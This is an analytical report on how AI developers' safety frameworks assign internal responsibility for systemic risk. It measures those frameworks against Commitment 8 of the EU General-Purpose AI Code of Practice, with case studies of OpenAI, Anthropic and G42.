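# How AI Developers' Safety Frameworks Assign Responsibility for Risk, Measured Against the EU Code of Practice

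## What the EU Code says about who answers for risk

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer says how it will test, monitor and control its most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes these frameworks as usually containing tests meant to reveal everything a model can do, thresholds of dangerous capability that trigger stronger protections, security measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and responses that range from limiting access to pausing development. Most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously.

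A threshold does little unless someone in the company has the job of reading the test results and someone has the authority to hold back a release because of them. The European Union has a written standard for dividing these responsibilities in Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"). General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different kinds of task.

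### From the Seoul pledge to the AI Act

Most of today's frameworks go back to voluntary commitments by 16 companies, which the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as the policy archive AGORA titles the text, committed each company to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in early 2025. One of its eight paragraphs, on accountability, commits the companies to build internal governance frameworks and assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". It does not specify which roles a company needs or who should hold them.

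Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with a framework by November 2025, more than half of which had announced theirs that year. Ten of the 12 had made the Seoul pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were Magic and Nvidia. Many of the measures in the frameworks are voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that AI companies kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

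The EU's 2024 AI Act made part of this a legal obligation. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure against digital and physical intrusion. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes the broadest of these four duties, which is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". None of the four specifies who inside a company should do the work.

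*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) compares the EU with nineteen other jurisdictions that host no leading developer. It finds that only the EU places a binding duty to evaluate on the company that builds the model.

### The Code's legal status and its signatories

The Code specifies what Article 55 leaves open. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its transparency and copyright chapters concern every provider of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, Safety and Security, concerns only the few whose models carry systemic risk.

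Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. A signatory can show that it meets Article 55 by adhering to the Code, and a developer that doesn't sign has to show this some other way. CSET slightly overstates the benefit of signing when it calls it a "presumption of conformity". Article 55(2) lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists, and only such a standard provides a presumption of conformity in the strict sense. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

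The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also lists xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Seven of the 12 companies that Bengio and colleagues counted as having safety frameworks are on the list. The other five, Meta, Nvidia, Naver, G42 and Magic, have not signed; Meta announced its refusal in July 2025. A company that has signed may not currently have any duties under the safety chapter. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules, and many signatories are smaller developers.

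Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these companies through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes escalating powers. The Office can demand documents, seek access to a model to run its own evaluations, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw or recall it. Fines reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company that falls short of Commitment 8 can be fined only if it has also breached the Act by doing so.

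The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues as the Office's "first tool of choice", though the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have a longer grace period, until 2 August 2027.

### Who supervises and who runs the company

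Commitment 8 has three measures. Measure 8.1 covers the division of responsibility, Measure 8.2 the resources of the people responsible, and Measure 8.3 the company's risk culture. All three use a term from European company law, "management body".

The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a full reproduction of the Code's chapter, defines the management body as a corporate organ with executive and supervisory functions. The executive function is to set strategy and run the company day to day, and the supervisory function is to oversee the people who do so. This definition covers large German companies, which have a separate board for each function. It also covers the typical American company, where outside directors on a single board do most of the supervising and the chief executive and other senior executives run the company.

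A simple AI company that followed Measure 8.1 closely would look like this:

```
Board of directors (supervisory function)
|-- Risk committee .................... risk oversight
|-- Head of internal audit ............ assurance, reporting to the board
|
|-- Chief executive and senior executives (executive function)
    |-- Head of research .............. risk ownership
    |   |-- Research team leads ....... ownership of their own projects
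    |-- Head of product ............... risk ownership
    |   |-- Product team leads ........ ownership of their own products
    |-- Chief risk officer ............ support and monitoring
```

### The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1

Risk oversight means supervising the company's whole process for assessing and reducing systemic risk. Risk ownership means managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping with that work and checking it. Assurance means giving the board, or another suitable independent body, grounds to believe the process is adequate.

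Signatories spread these responsibilities across five levels of the organisation:

- the supervisory side of the management body, or a separate independent body such as a council
- the executive side of the management body
- the operational teams concerned
- internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit department, if the company has them
- external assurance providers, such as outside auditors, if the company has them

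Signatories assign responsibility for risk "as suitable for" their governance structure and complexity, which gives them considerable latitude. Measure 8.1 therefore also describes one specific arrangement. A signatory that adopts it, as appropriate for the risks its models pose, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. A company may choose a different arrangement, but it must then justify it.

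Under that arrangement, oversight belongs to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to one or more suitable independent bodies. Ownership belongs to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They delegate parts of this responsibility to the managers of particular research areas or products.

At least one member of the executive function must be responsible for support and monitoring, and that person "must not also be responsible" for core business that may produce systemic risk. The Code's examples are a chief risk officer and a vice president in charge of the safety framework. A party such as a chief audit executive or a head of internal audit is responsible for assurance, supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent and by outside assurance where appropriate.

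The Code sets lighter requirements for smaller companies. One board member, rather than a committee, may have the main responsibility for oversight. One person in the executive function has to support and monitor the risk process, but the Code doesn't explicitly bar that person from running research or products, as it does at larger companies. The board itself periodically assesses the process instead of an internal audit function.

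### Resources and culture

Measure 8.2 requires management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources to everyone who holds one of the four responsibilities. These resources must include people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. A chief risk officer with no staff and no access to test results could do little to manage risk. The need for computing power is particular to AI, since evaluating a large model properly takes capacity that research and product teams also want.

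Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and to ensure that those responsible take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". It explains what this means in practice only through seven example indicators. Three concern how decisions are made: leaders explain the framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess risk have enough independence and the right incentives to judge it without bias. The other four can be observed more directly. Three of these are that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns, that employees use the internal reporting channels and get a proper response, and that the company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year. The last is that the company does not retaliate, whether by dismissal, demotion, legal action or a hostile working environment, against people who give the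 authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

This is still fairly abstract, and in 2025 *Global AI Governance Overview* criticised the Code for giving too little guidance on turning its requirements into working risk management. The European Commission has since published a study of this one commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It analyses the legal meaning of all three measures, relates them to practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

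### The three lines model

The arrangement in Measure 8.1 closely resembles the "three lines of defence", a scheme that banks and auditors have used for about two decades. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed the scheme for AI companies about two and a half years before the Code appeared. Both the paper and the Code describe a "cascading responsibility structure" beneath the executives and name the chief risk officer and the chief audit executive.

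In the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 version, the first line is the part of the business that makes the product and manages its risks. The second line is made up of specialists, typically in risk management and compliance, who help and challenge the business. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of both and reports to the board. In the Code's terms, the three lines are responsible for ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, respectively, and the board above them is responsible for oversight. NTMA's *Risk Management* describes the same design at Ireland's state treasury agency, where business areas own their risks from day to day and internal audit provides independent assurance on the whole system.

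The model's origins are obscure. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, suggested something similar in 1999, and the model spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which failures of risk management had helped to cause. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI labs had adopted it, although the technology companies did have internal audit departments.

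The people who take risks should be separate from the people who check those risks, partly because of incentives. A head of research usually stands to gain from a release and may lose by delaying it, which makes that person a poor sole judge of whether the model is safe enough. Schuett adds three practical arguments. A clear division of roles can expose gaps, such as a risk that two teams each believe the other is handling. Independent auditors can find procedures that seem sound as written but fail in use. The separation also gives the board its own source of information inside the company, which is useful because its outside members work part-time and otherwise depend on executives.

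Schuett reports serious objections. Risk specialists may work too closely with the people they check and adopt those people's appetite for risk, or they may lack the expertise to challenge them. They may also fail to notice that they see only what the business chooses to show them. Several layers of control can create a false sense of security, because everyone assumes that someone else is in charge.

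The first of these objections has some force against the Code. The Basel Committee's governance principles for banks, in the glossary published by the Bank for International Settlements, describe the responsibilities of risk management, compliance and internal audit as "independent from management". The Code requires its monitoring executive to be independent only of research and product development. That person is still a member of the executive function, and may well answer to the same chief executive who wants the model released. This makes assurance more important, because it is the only one of the two checking roles that reports to the board. Another weakness is that the Code allows several executives to share ownership of a risk, whereas Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility because that can dilute it.

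There is very little evidence that the model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest research covers internal audit alone, such as a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. That sample is small, and the survey measured only perceptions. Commitment 8 therefore rests on plausible reasoning and long use in other industries, and following it fully does not show that a company's models are safer.

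### What the framework must contain and what the public gets to see

Measure 1.1 requires the safety framework to include "a description of how systemic risk responsibility is allocated" under Commitment 8. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market and give the AI Office the complete, unredacted text within five business days after approval.

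The public is entitled to see much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish only a summarised version of the framework, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company whose models all qualify as "similarly safe or safer" than certain models already assessed need not publish a summary. The measure doesn't specify what a framework summary must contain, although it specifies some of the contents for public summaries of model reports, the separate documents that signatories write about each model. A signatory could therefore leave its division of responsibilities out of the public version and still comply.

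CSET criticised these limits in 2025 because they reduce outside scrutiny of safety practices. When a published framework mentions no internal auditor, an outside reader cannot tell whether the company has none or described one in the copy it sent to the AI Office. The older, purely voluntary Seoul pledge is more demanding on this point. It commits companies to public transparency about how they carry out their promises, including the one on roles and resources, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

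## Choosing the texts, the dates and the standard

A published framework can look strong or weak against Commitment 8 depending on how strictly one interprets the Code, which of the company's documents one reads and how old they are. For example, the framework of G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, sets up a Frontier AI Governance Board. The most detailed independent assessment of these frameworks gives the board 90% as a management risk committee, but the board's members are company officers, so it may not count as independent oversight under the Code. G42 hasn't signed the Code, so it would not be breaking a promise if it fell short.

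### Which words bind

The word "will" marks what every signatory has to do. Signatories "will clearly define" responsibilities for systemic risk, and Measure 8.1 lists four of them after the word "includes". The chapter's glossary, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines "including" as introducing a minimum. A signatory therefore has to assign all four, and can't omit assurance just because it has no audit department. The four kinds of resources in Measure 8.2 are also a minimum under this definition.

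Companies may distribute these responsibilities "as suitable", but of the five organisational levels the measure lists, only internal and external assurance providers are listed with the words "if available". A company therefore misses a duty if neither its board nor an independent body in the board's place has a part in managing systemic risk.

| Force | Wording in the Code | What it covers in Commitment 8 |
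|---|---|---|
| Required | "will" | Defining all four responsibilities; overseeing resources; promoting a healthy risk culture |
| Required, but adaptable | "as suitable", "as appropriate", "if available" | Which level holds which responsibility; how far to use outside assurance |
| Optional, with a legal benefit | "presumed to be fulfilled, if" | The arrangement with a board committee, risk-owning executives, a separate monitoring executive and an assurance lead |
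| Illustrative | "e.g.", "examples of indicators" | Job titles such as chief risk officer; the seven signs of a healthy risk culture |

The glossary defines "appropriate" more strictly than everyday usage does, as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. So a company can't call its audit arrangements appropriate merely because they are convenient.

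A signatory gets the presumption of fulfilment only if it adopts all four elements, because the text requires adherence to "all of the following". A signatory that adopts only three can still comply with Measure 8.1. Suppose the executive who monitors risk at a large developer also runs a research division. The developer loses the presumption, but the general duty doesn't bar one person from holding both jobs. The developer could argue that another safeguard, such as regular outside reviews reported to the board, works equally well. Recital 6 of the chapter leaves room for this argument because it recognises alternative means that are more efficient and produce equal or better safety outcomes.

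The company would have to be able to support the argument. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to record their risk processes, key decisions and justification for relying on a particular practice, and to give these records to the AI Office on request, though the public may never see them. Even full adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, according to the objectives at the head of the chapter (European Commission, 2025).

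These distinctions are easy to lose. In a table of risk governance indicators, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared five developers' frameworks with the Code and paraphrased the optional arrangement as duties, such as "Signatories will designate an assurance role". A developer with no head of internal audit or similar person would be in breach under that paraphrase, but under the Code's own wording it has given up the presumption, and the AI Office would then want to know who else gives the board grounds to trust the risk process.

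### The lighter route for smaller firms

Recital 8 calls for simpler ways to comply for small and medium-sized enterprises and for "small mid-caps", the next size up. Under EU rules, a small mid-cap has fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or total assets of up to €129 million. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are all far too large to qualify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its models in the EU, but the subsidiary wouldn't qualify either, because the size test also counts the companies that control it.

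The easier terms apply to oversight, monitoring and assurance, but not to ownership. When a small firm's board assesses the risk process in place of an internal auditor, it may not have to do much. In the Code's example, the board could approve the company's own assessment of whether its framework is still adequate.

A missing feature therefore means different things in different frameworks. A startup that makes one director responsible for overseeing systemic risk meets that element of the presumption, but Google would not meet it by doing the same and would have to justify the arrangement under the general duty.

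### What the Commission's study adds

The study of Commitment 8 that the European Commission published on 28 October 2026 asks how providers should interpret the commitment and what they should put first when they carry it out. It uses the three usual methods of EU legal interpretation:

- literal interpretation, which looks at the ordinary meaning of the words
- systematic interpretation, which looks at the surrounding text and related law
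- teleological interpretation, which looks at a provision's purpose

It also considers the general principles of EU law, especially proportionality, which limits a burden to what is needed to achieve its aim, and *effet utile*, which favours interpretations that give a rule practical effect. Besides the checklist for Measure 8.1, it sets implementation priorities for each of the three measures.

The study has modest legal standing because its practical recommendations don't amend the Code. Recital 9 commits signatories to interpreting the chapter in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office, but it is unclear whether a study of this kind counts as guidance. The Publications Office lists the Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office, as the author, so a company that departs from the checklist would be wise to have its reasons ready. The study came out more than 15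 months after the Code and nearly three months after enforcement began, so no company could have used it when writing its 2025 framework.

The same methods can be applied to whether G42's board is an "independent body (such as a council or board)" under Measure 8.1. The ordinary meaning of the phrase doesn't settle this, because the Code doesn't specify what the body must be independent of. The glossary defines only "independent external", which describes someone with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The drafters used that term elsewhere when they wanted outsiders, so an independent body can presumably sit inside the company.

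The surrounding text is less favourable to G42. Measure 8.1 offers the independent body as a substitute for the supervisory side of the management body, which oversees executive decisions, and lists the executive side as a separate level. The purpose of oversight also counts against G42, since officers who answer to the chief executive are badly placed to supervise the chief executive. So does *effet utile*, because if a committee of executives could be the independent body, a company could fill both levels with the same people and the distinction between them would have no effect.

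The board more likely fails than passes as an independent oversight body, because oversight covers the executives themselves. G42 could reply that officers who neither build nor sell models have no stake in a release. That doesn't help much with oversight, though it would help with support and monitoring, where the presumption only requires separation from the business that creates the risk. A committee of directors above the board would be more likely to pass.

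### Several documents from one company

A large developer may have up to four texts on the same subject: a voluntary safety policy, a framework written for California, the full framework it sends to the AI Office, and a public summary of that framework.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. The framework must cover the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, but the statute doesn't prescribe particular roles. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

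The California document is useful to outside readers because the company has to publish it. But the fine depends on what the company has promised, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises few and general. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported an early dispute over such promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including assessments of "loss of control" dangers.

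OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the Code. The older Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026) and includes practices that go beyond current law. The choice of document affects who appears responsible for oversight. The Future of Life Institute, working from the Preparedness Framework, credited oversight to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. In the newer document, OpenAI assigns oversight "for EU purposes" to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited. That document's section on responsibilities fits on a page and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company governs deployment, so a fair reading of OpenAI needs both texts.

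Anthropic sets out its commitments in several documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is voluntary by its own description, and the company meets legal requirements that exceed or differ from it "through separate documents". One of these is the Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, which according to Anthropic covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage or loss of control by AI. The Code also requires a framework, and Anthropic's statement on the Code described such frameworks as building on the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the policy doesn't mention an internal auditor, one of the other documents still might.

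METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template that gives an idea of what a framework written for the Code could contain (METR, 2025). METR drew it mainly from the Code's safety chapter and warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code. The template is written from the point of view of a hypothetical developer, so it is not evidence of what any real company does.

### Which versions were in force

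The natural dates for a comparison are 10 July 2025, when the Commission published the Code, and late 2026, after the AI Office had gained its enforcement powers. Companies wrote the texts in force on the earlier date before the Code was final, so measuring those texts against the Code shows how much of Commitment 8 the companies had already adopted voluntarily.

This involves some hindsight, but less than it may seem, because a company drafting its framework in early 2025 could draw on the Seoul pledge, Schuett's 2022 proposal and *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies* (2024). In that paper, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed a minimum set of risk governance components.

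Five of the developers have since replaced or supplemented the texts they had in July 2025:

| Developer | In force on 10 July 2025 | Later texts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (14 May 2025) | Version 3.0 (24 February 2026), revised up to 3.4 (8 July 2026); Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (15 April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026), alongside the Preparedness Framework |
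| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (22 September 2025) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, first version (February 2025) | Version 1.1 (14 July 2025) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, draft (February 2025) | Full version (20 August 2025) |

Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Nvidia published their first frameworks in February 2025, around the time of the summit in France. Those versions were in force when the Code appeared. Microsoft's is titled Frontier Governance Framework, as is the document OpenAI issued 15 months later. A gap in any of these five texts is weak evidence about the company in late 2026, particularly if SB 53 has since required it to publish another framework.

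Mistral AI made the Seoul pledge and has signed the Code, but Bengio and colleagues did not count it among the companies with a framework in November 2025. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, the Code requires it to have a framework, though the public may not be able to read all of it.

Third-party comparisons need checking for the dates of the frameworks they cover. Three of the five frameworks that the Future of Life Institute compared came out after the Code, Meta's by only four days, so they can't serve as the July 2025 baseline. The institute labels its Google DeepMind column version 3.0 but marks the entries on decisions, monitoring and oversight as coming from version 2.0, so the column doesn't show whether Google DeepMind kept those arrangements in the newer version.

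Small revisions can matter too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) differed from its predecessor only in a footnote about which malicious insiders the company's security standard had to withstand. Version 3.2 followed the 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, by nine weeks. According to Anthropic, it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the company's directors, to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. It also required regular briefings for the trust.

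### What SaferAI's scores measure

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published their study in December 2025. They assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, giving 780 pairs of company and criterion. For each pair, they provide a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The criteria come from a scheme that Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025, which adapts practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. The criteria cover how companies identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, treat them, and govern the whole process.

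Overall scores are low, from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. On governance, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 49%, G42 38%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%, against a median of 20%. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best performer on each criterion. For governance this was 75%, which is 55 percentage points above the median, compared with gaps of 33 points for risk treatment and 22 for risk analysis and evaluation.

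One explanation they offer is that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods still in development. If that's right, companies can't easily blame immature AI safety science for gaps in their governance, since most of what they lack is already in some other company's framework.

These percentages don't measure compliance with the Code, partly because the subject matter differs. Stelling and colleagues divide governance into decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board-level oversight, risk culture and transparency. The Future of Life Institute uses almost the same headings in its table and places the Code's measures beside them, which shows where the two standards overlap. Audit, for instance, corresponds to assurance under Measure 8.1, and risk culture to Measure 8.3. The Code covers transparency under other commitments.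 It also has a separate measure for resource allocation, which has no heading of its own in either scheme.

An average also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Under Commitment 8, a company with excellent channels for raising concerns but nobody overseeing risk has still missed a duty. A low score doesn't show that a company lacks a given measure. Stelling and colleagues caution that documented commitments may not reflect practice, that they score the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. Google DeepMind's 12% is a score for one document, and its parent company is one of the big technology companies that Schuett found to have internal audit departments, even if they don't organise AI risk around them.

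The scores are also a year old and predate both OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, so they don't show either company's position in late 2026. The quotations and reasoning behind the scores still help locate the relevant passages in the 2025 texts.

G42's results show how far the two standards can diverge. It scored 90% for a management-level risk committee, which Commitment 8 doesn't specifically require, while Stelling and colleagues treat oversight by a company's board of directors under a separate heading. G42 also scored higher than OpenAI on governance overall, although OpenAI's board had a Safety and Security Committee that could reverse management's decisions, which is much closer to what the Code means by risk oversight.

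### Three possible verdicts

Each duty gets one of three verdicts, based on the company's public text. A company has met a duty on paper if its text assigns the responsibility to an identifiable person or body whose position fits the Code's requirements. The duties on resources and culture depend less on who holds a role, so for these the text must contain a definite commitment to what the measure requires. A company can meet a duty on paper without adopting the arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient, although adopting it makes the judgement easier.

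The duty is partly met on paper if the text covers only some of it, or assigns it to someone whose position may not fit the duty. In all other cases the verdict is "not shown". A company can receive this verdict because it lacks the arrangement or because it has described it only to the AI Office. Some companies, such as Meta, Nvidia and G42, haven't signed the Code, so their verdicts compare their texts with a standard they never accepted.

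G42's Frontier AI Governance Board would by itself be rated "partly met on paper" for oversight, because the company has given the board a role in governing risk but filled it with its own officers. To meet the duty on paper, G42's framework would also have to make the company's directors, or a body independent of its executives, responsible for supervising the whole risk process.

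## Finding who decides and who can challenge the decision

The role of owning risk needs to be judged together with the role of support and monitoring, because the Code's arrangement for a large developer gives the two roles to different executives. A framework can describe both in detail and still not match this arrangement if the same person holds both.

### Five steps for reading a framework

1. Find who approves the training of a model and who approves its release.
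2. Find who can stop training or release, and whether that person can overrule the chief executive.
3. Trace who delegates to whom beneath the executives.
4. Find who assesses the risk.
5. Check whether that assessor also runs research or products.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development. If a company deliberately changes a released model in a way that undermines its earlier case for safety, it must finish a new assessment before offering the changed version. A framework that describes only how the company approves a launch doesn't show who makes these other decisions. The Code doesn't specify who the approver should be, but its glossary implies that there is one, because it treats a framework or model report as "confirmed" only once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures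 require.

The verbs in a framework help identify who can stop a model. Someone who approves or determines something shares in the decision, while someone who reviews, recommends or advises doesn't. Commitment 8 gives nobody a veto, so a monitoring executive may satisfy it even if the chief executive can reject their advice. But a veto affects how to classify a role, because someone whose consent the company needs before a release partly owns the risk, even if their job title suggests they only check it.

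For the third step, a phrase such as "or their delegates" shows that a company lets executives delegate ownership, but not who ends up responsible.

The fourth step depends on how the work of risk assessment is divided. The owner manages the whole process of assessing and reducing risk, but the presumption of fulfilment assigns "conducting risk assessments" to the monitoring executive. An evaluation team that reports to the head of research would therefore fit the arrangement poorly, even if a separate risk officer read its results.

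The last step often requires sources other than the framework, such as company announcements and securities filings, because whether two jobs are separate depends on who holds them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers the position in July 2025. It matches excerpts from company documents to individual measures in the third draft of the Code, not the final text.

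Ownership also includes managing the response to serious incidents. A company may cover this in its SB 53 framework instead of its voluntary policy, so the verdicts on ownership here are based on who makes decisions about models.

### What companies specify and what they leave out

In the 2025 frameworks, companies described how they would reach a release decision much better than they described who would check it. The scores that Stelling and colleagues gave for decision-making and challenge show this:

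| Feature of the framework | Scores among the 12 companies | Closest responsibility in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| A protocol for release decisions | 10 companies at 50% or more | Ownership |
| Defined risk owners | Microsoft 75% | Ownership |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25%; the other eight 0% | Support and monitoring |
| A committee that advises management | OpenAI 90% | Support and monitoring |
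| People whose job is to challenge management | None above 50% | Support and monitoring |
| A central risk function | None above 50% | Support and monitoring |

The high scores for release protocols need careful interpretation because a protocol can set out the evidence and conditions for a go or no-go decision without naming the person who makes it. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development.

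A company can usually look to a competitor's framework for the parts of governance it lacks, but not for those in the last two rows. No company scored above 50% for a challenge function or a central risk function, so a developer that wanted a good example of either would have to look to banks or other established industries.

The scores show gaps in the public texts. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI, got no credit for an executive whose main job is risk. But not every feature in the table is legally required. A company with neither an advisory committee nor a chief risk officer could still assign support and monitoring to someone else.

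### Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's voluntary policy gives the final decision to two people. Under the July 2026 version, internal experts assess the risks of Anthropic's models and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders to comment.

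The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two "make the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

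Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every new model, so it can release a model between reports. Such a release falls under another of the officer's duties, which is to use the company's risk assessments to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions. The policy doesn't define which decisions are relevant.

Anthropic's policy also does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree about a development or deployment plan. The wording suggests that either can block a plan the other supports, because it joins the two with "and". The policy uses "or" when it lets the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust decide alone whether the public version of a Risk Report omits too much. Anthropic could have used "or" for plans too if it had wanted either person to be able to approve them alone.

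The power to block a model has mattered more since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current version promises a delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but that now depends on the judgement of the people in charge.

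The officer's six listed duties fall on both sides of the Code's division:

| Duty of the Responsible Scaling Officer | Closest responsibility in the Code |
|---|---|
| Approving relevant development and deployment decisions | Ownership |
| Overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including resources | Both |
| Making judgement calls on what the policy means | Both |
| Reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy | Support and monitoring |
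| Receiving and addressing reports of noncompliance | Support and monitoring |
| Proposing updates to the policy | Support and monitoring |

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest mark for an executive risk officer, but could not tell whether the officer makes decisions about risk or advises and challenges the people who make them. The officer does both under the 2026 text, which explains the uncertainty. An officer who approves a release and also interprets the rules that apply to it is partly checking their own decision.

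The policy doesn't name the officer or bar the officer from holding another job. In October 2024, AI Productivity, a technology site, reported that co-founder and Chief Science Officer Jared Kaplan was taking over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who remained chief technology officer. NeuronFeed's *Jared Kaplan*, an unofficial profile from mid-2026, still gives Kaplan both roles. Both officers named in these accounts also held one of the company's top technical jobs.

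A chief science officer presumably runs research, which is the Code's first example of business that may produce systemic risk. In the policy, Anthropic promises staff that they can report noncompliance to at least one executive "who does not report to the RSO". This is a small hint that some executives may report to the RSO, who would then have a management role too. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's research teams report to Kaplan, but Anthropic would need to show that Kaplan isn't responsible for research before it could rely on the RSO for the presumption of fulfilment.

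Kaplan's position as a founder also matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock market listing, gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A chief executive would find it hard to sideline a fellow founder who objected to a release. But being a founder also makes Kaplan a less detached judge of the company's plans than an outside appointee would be.

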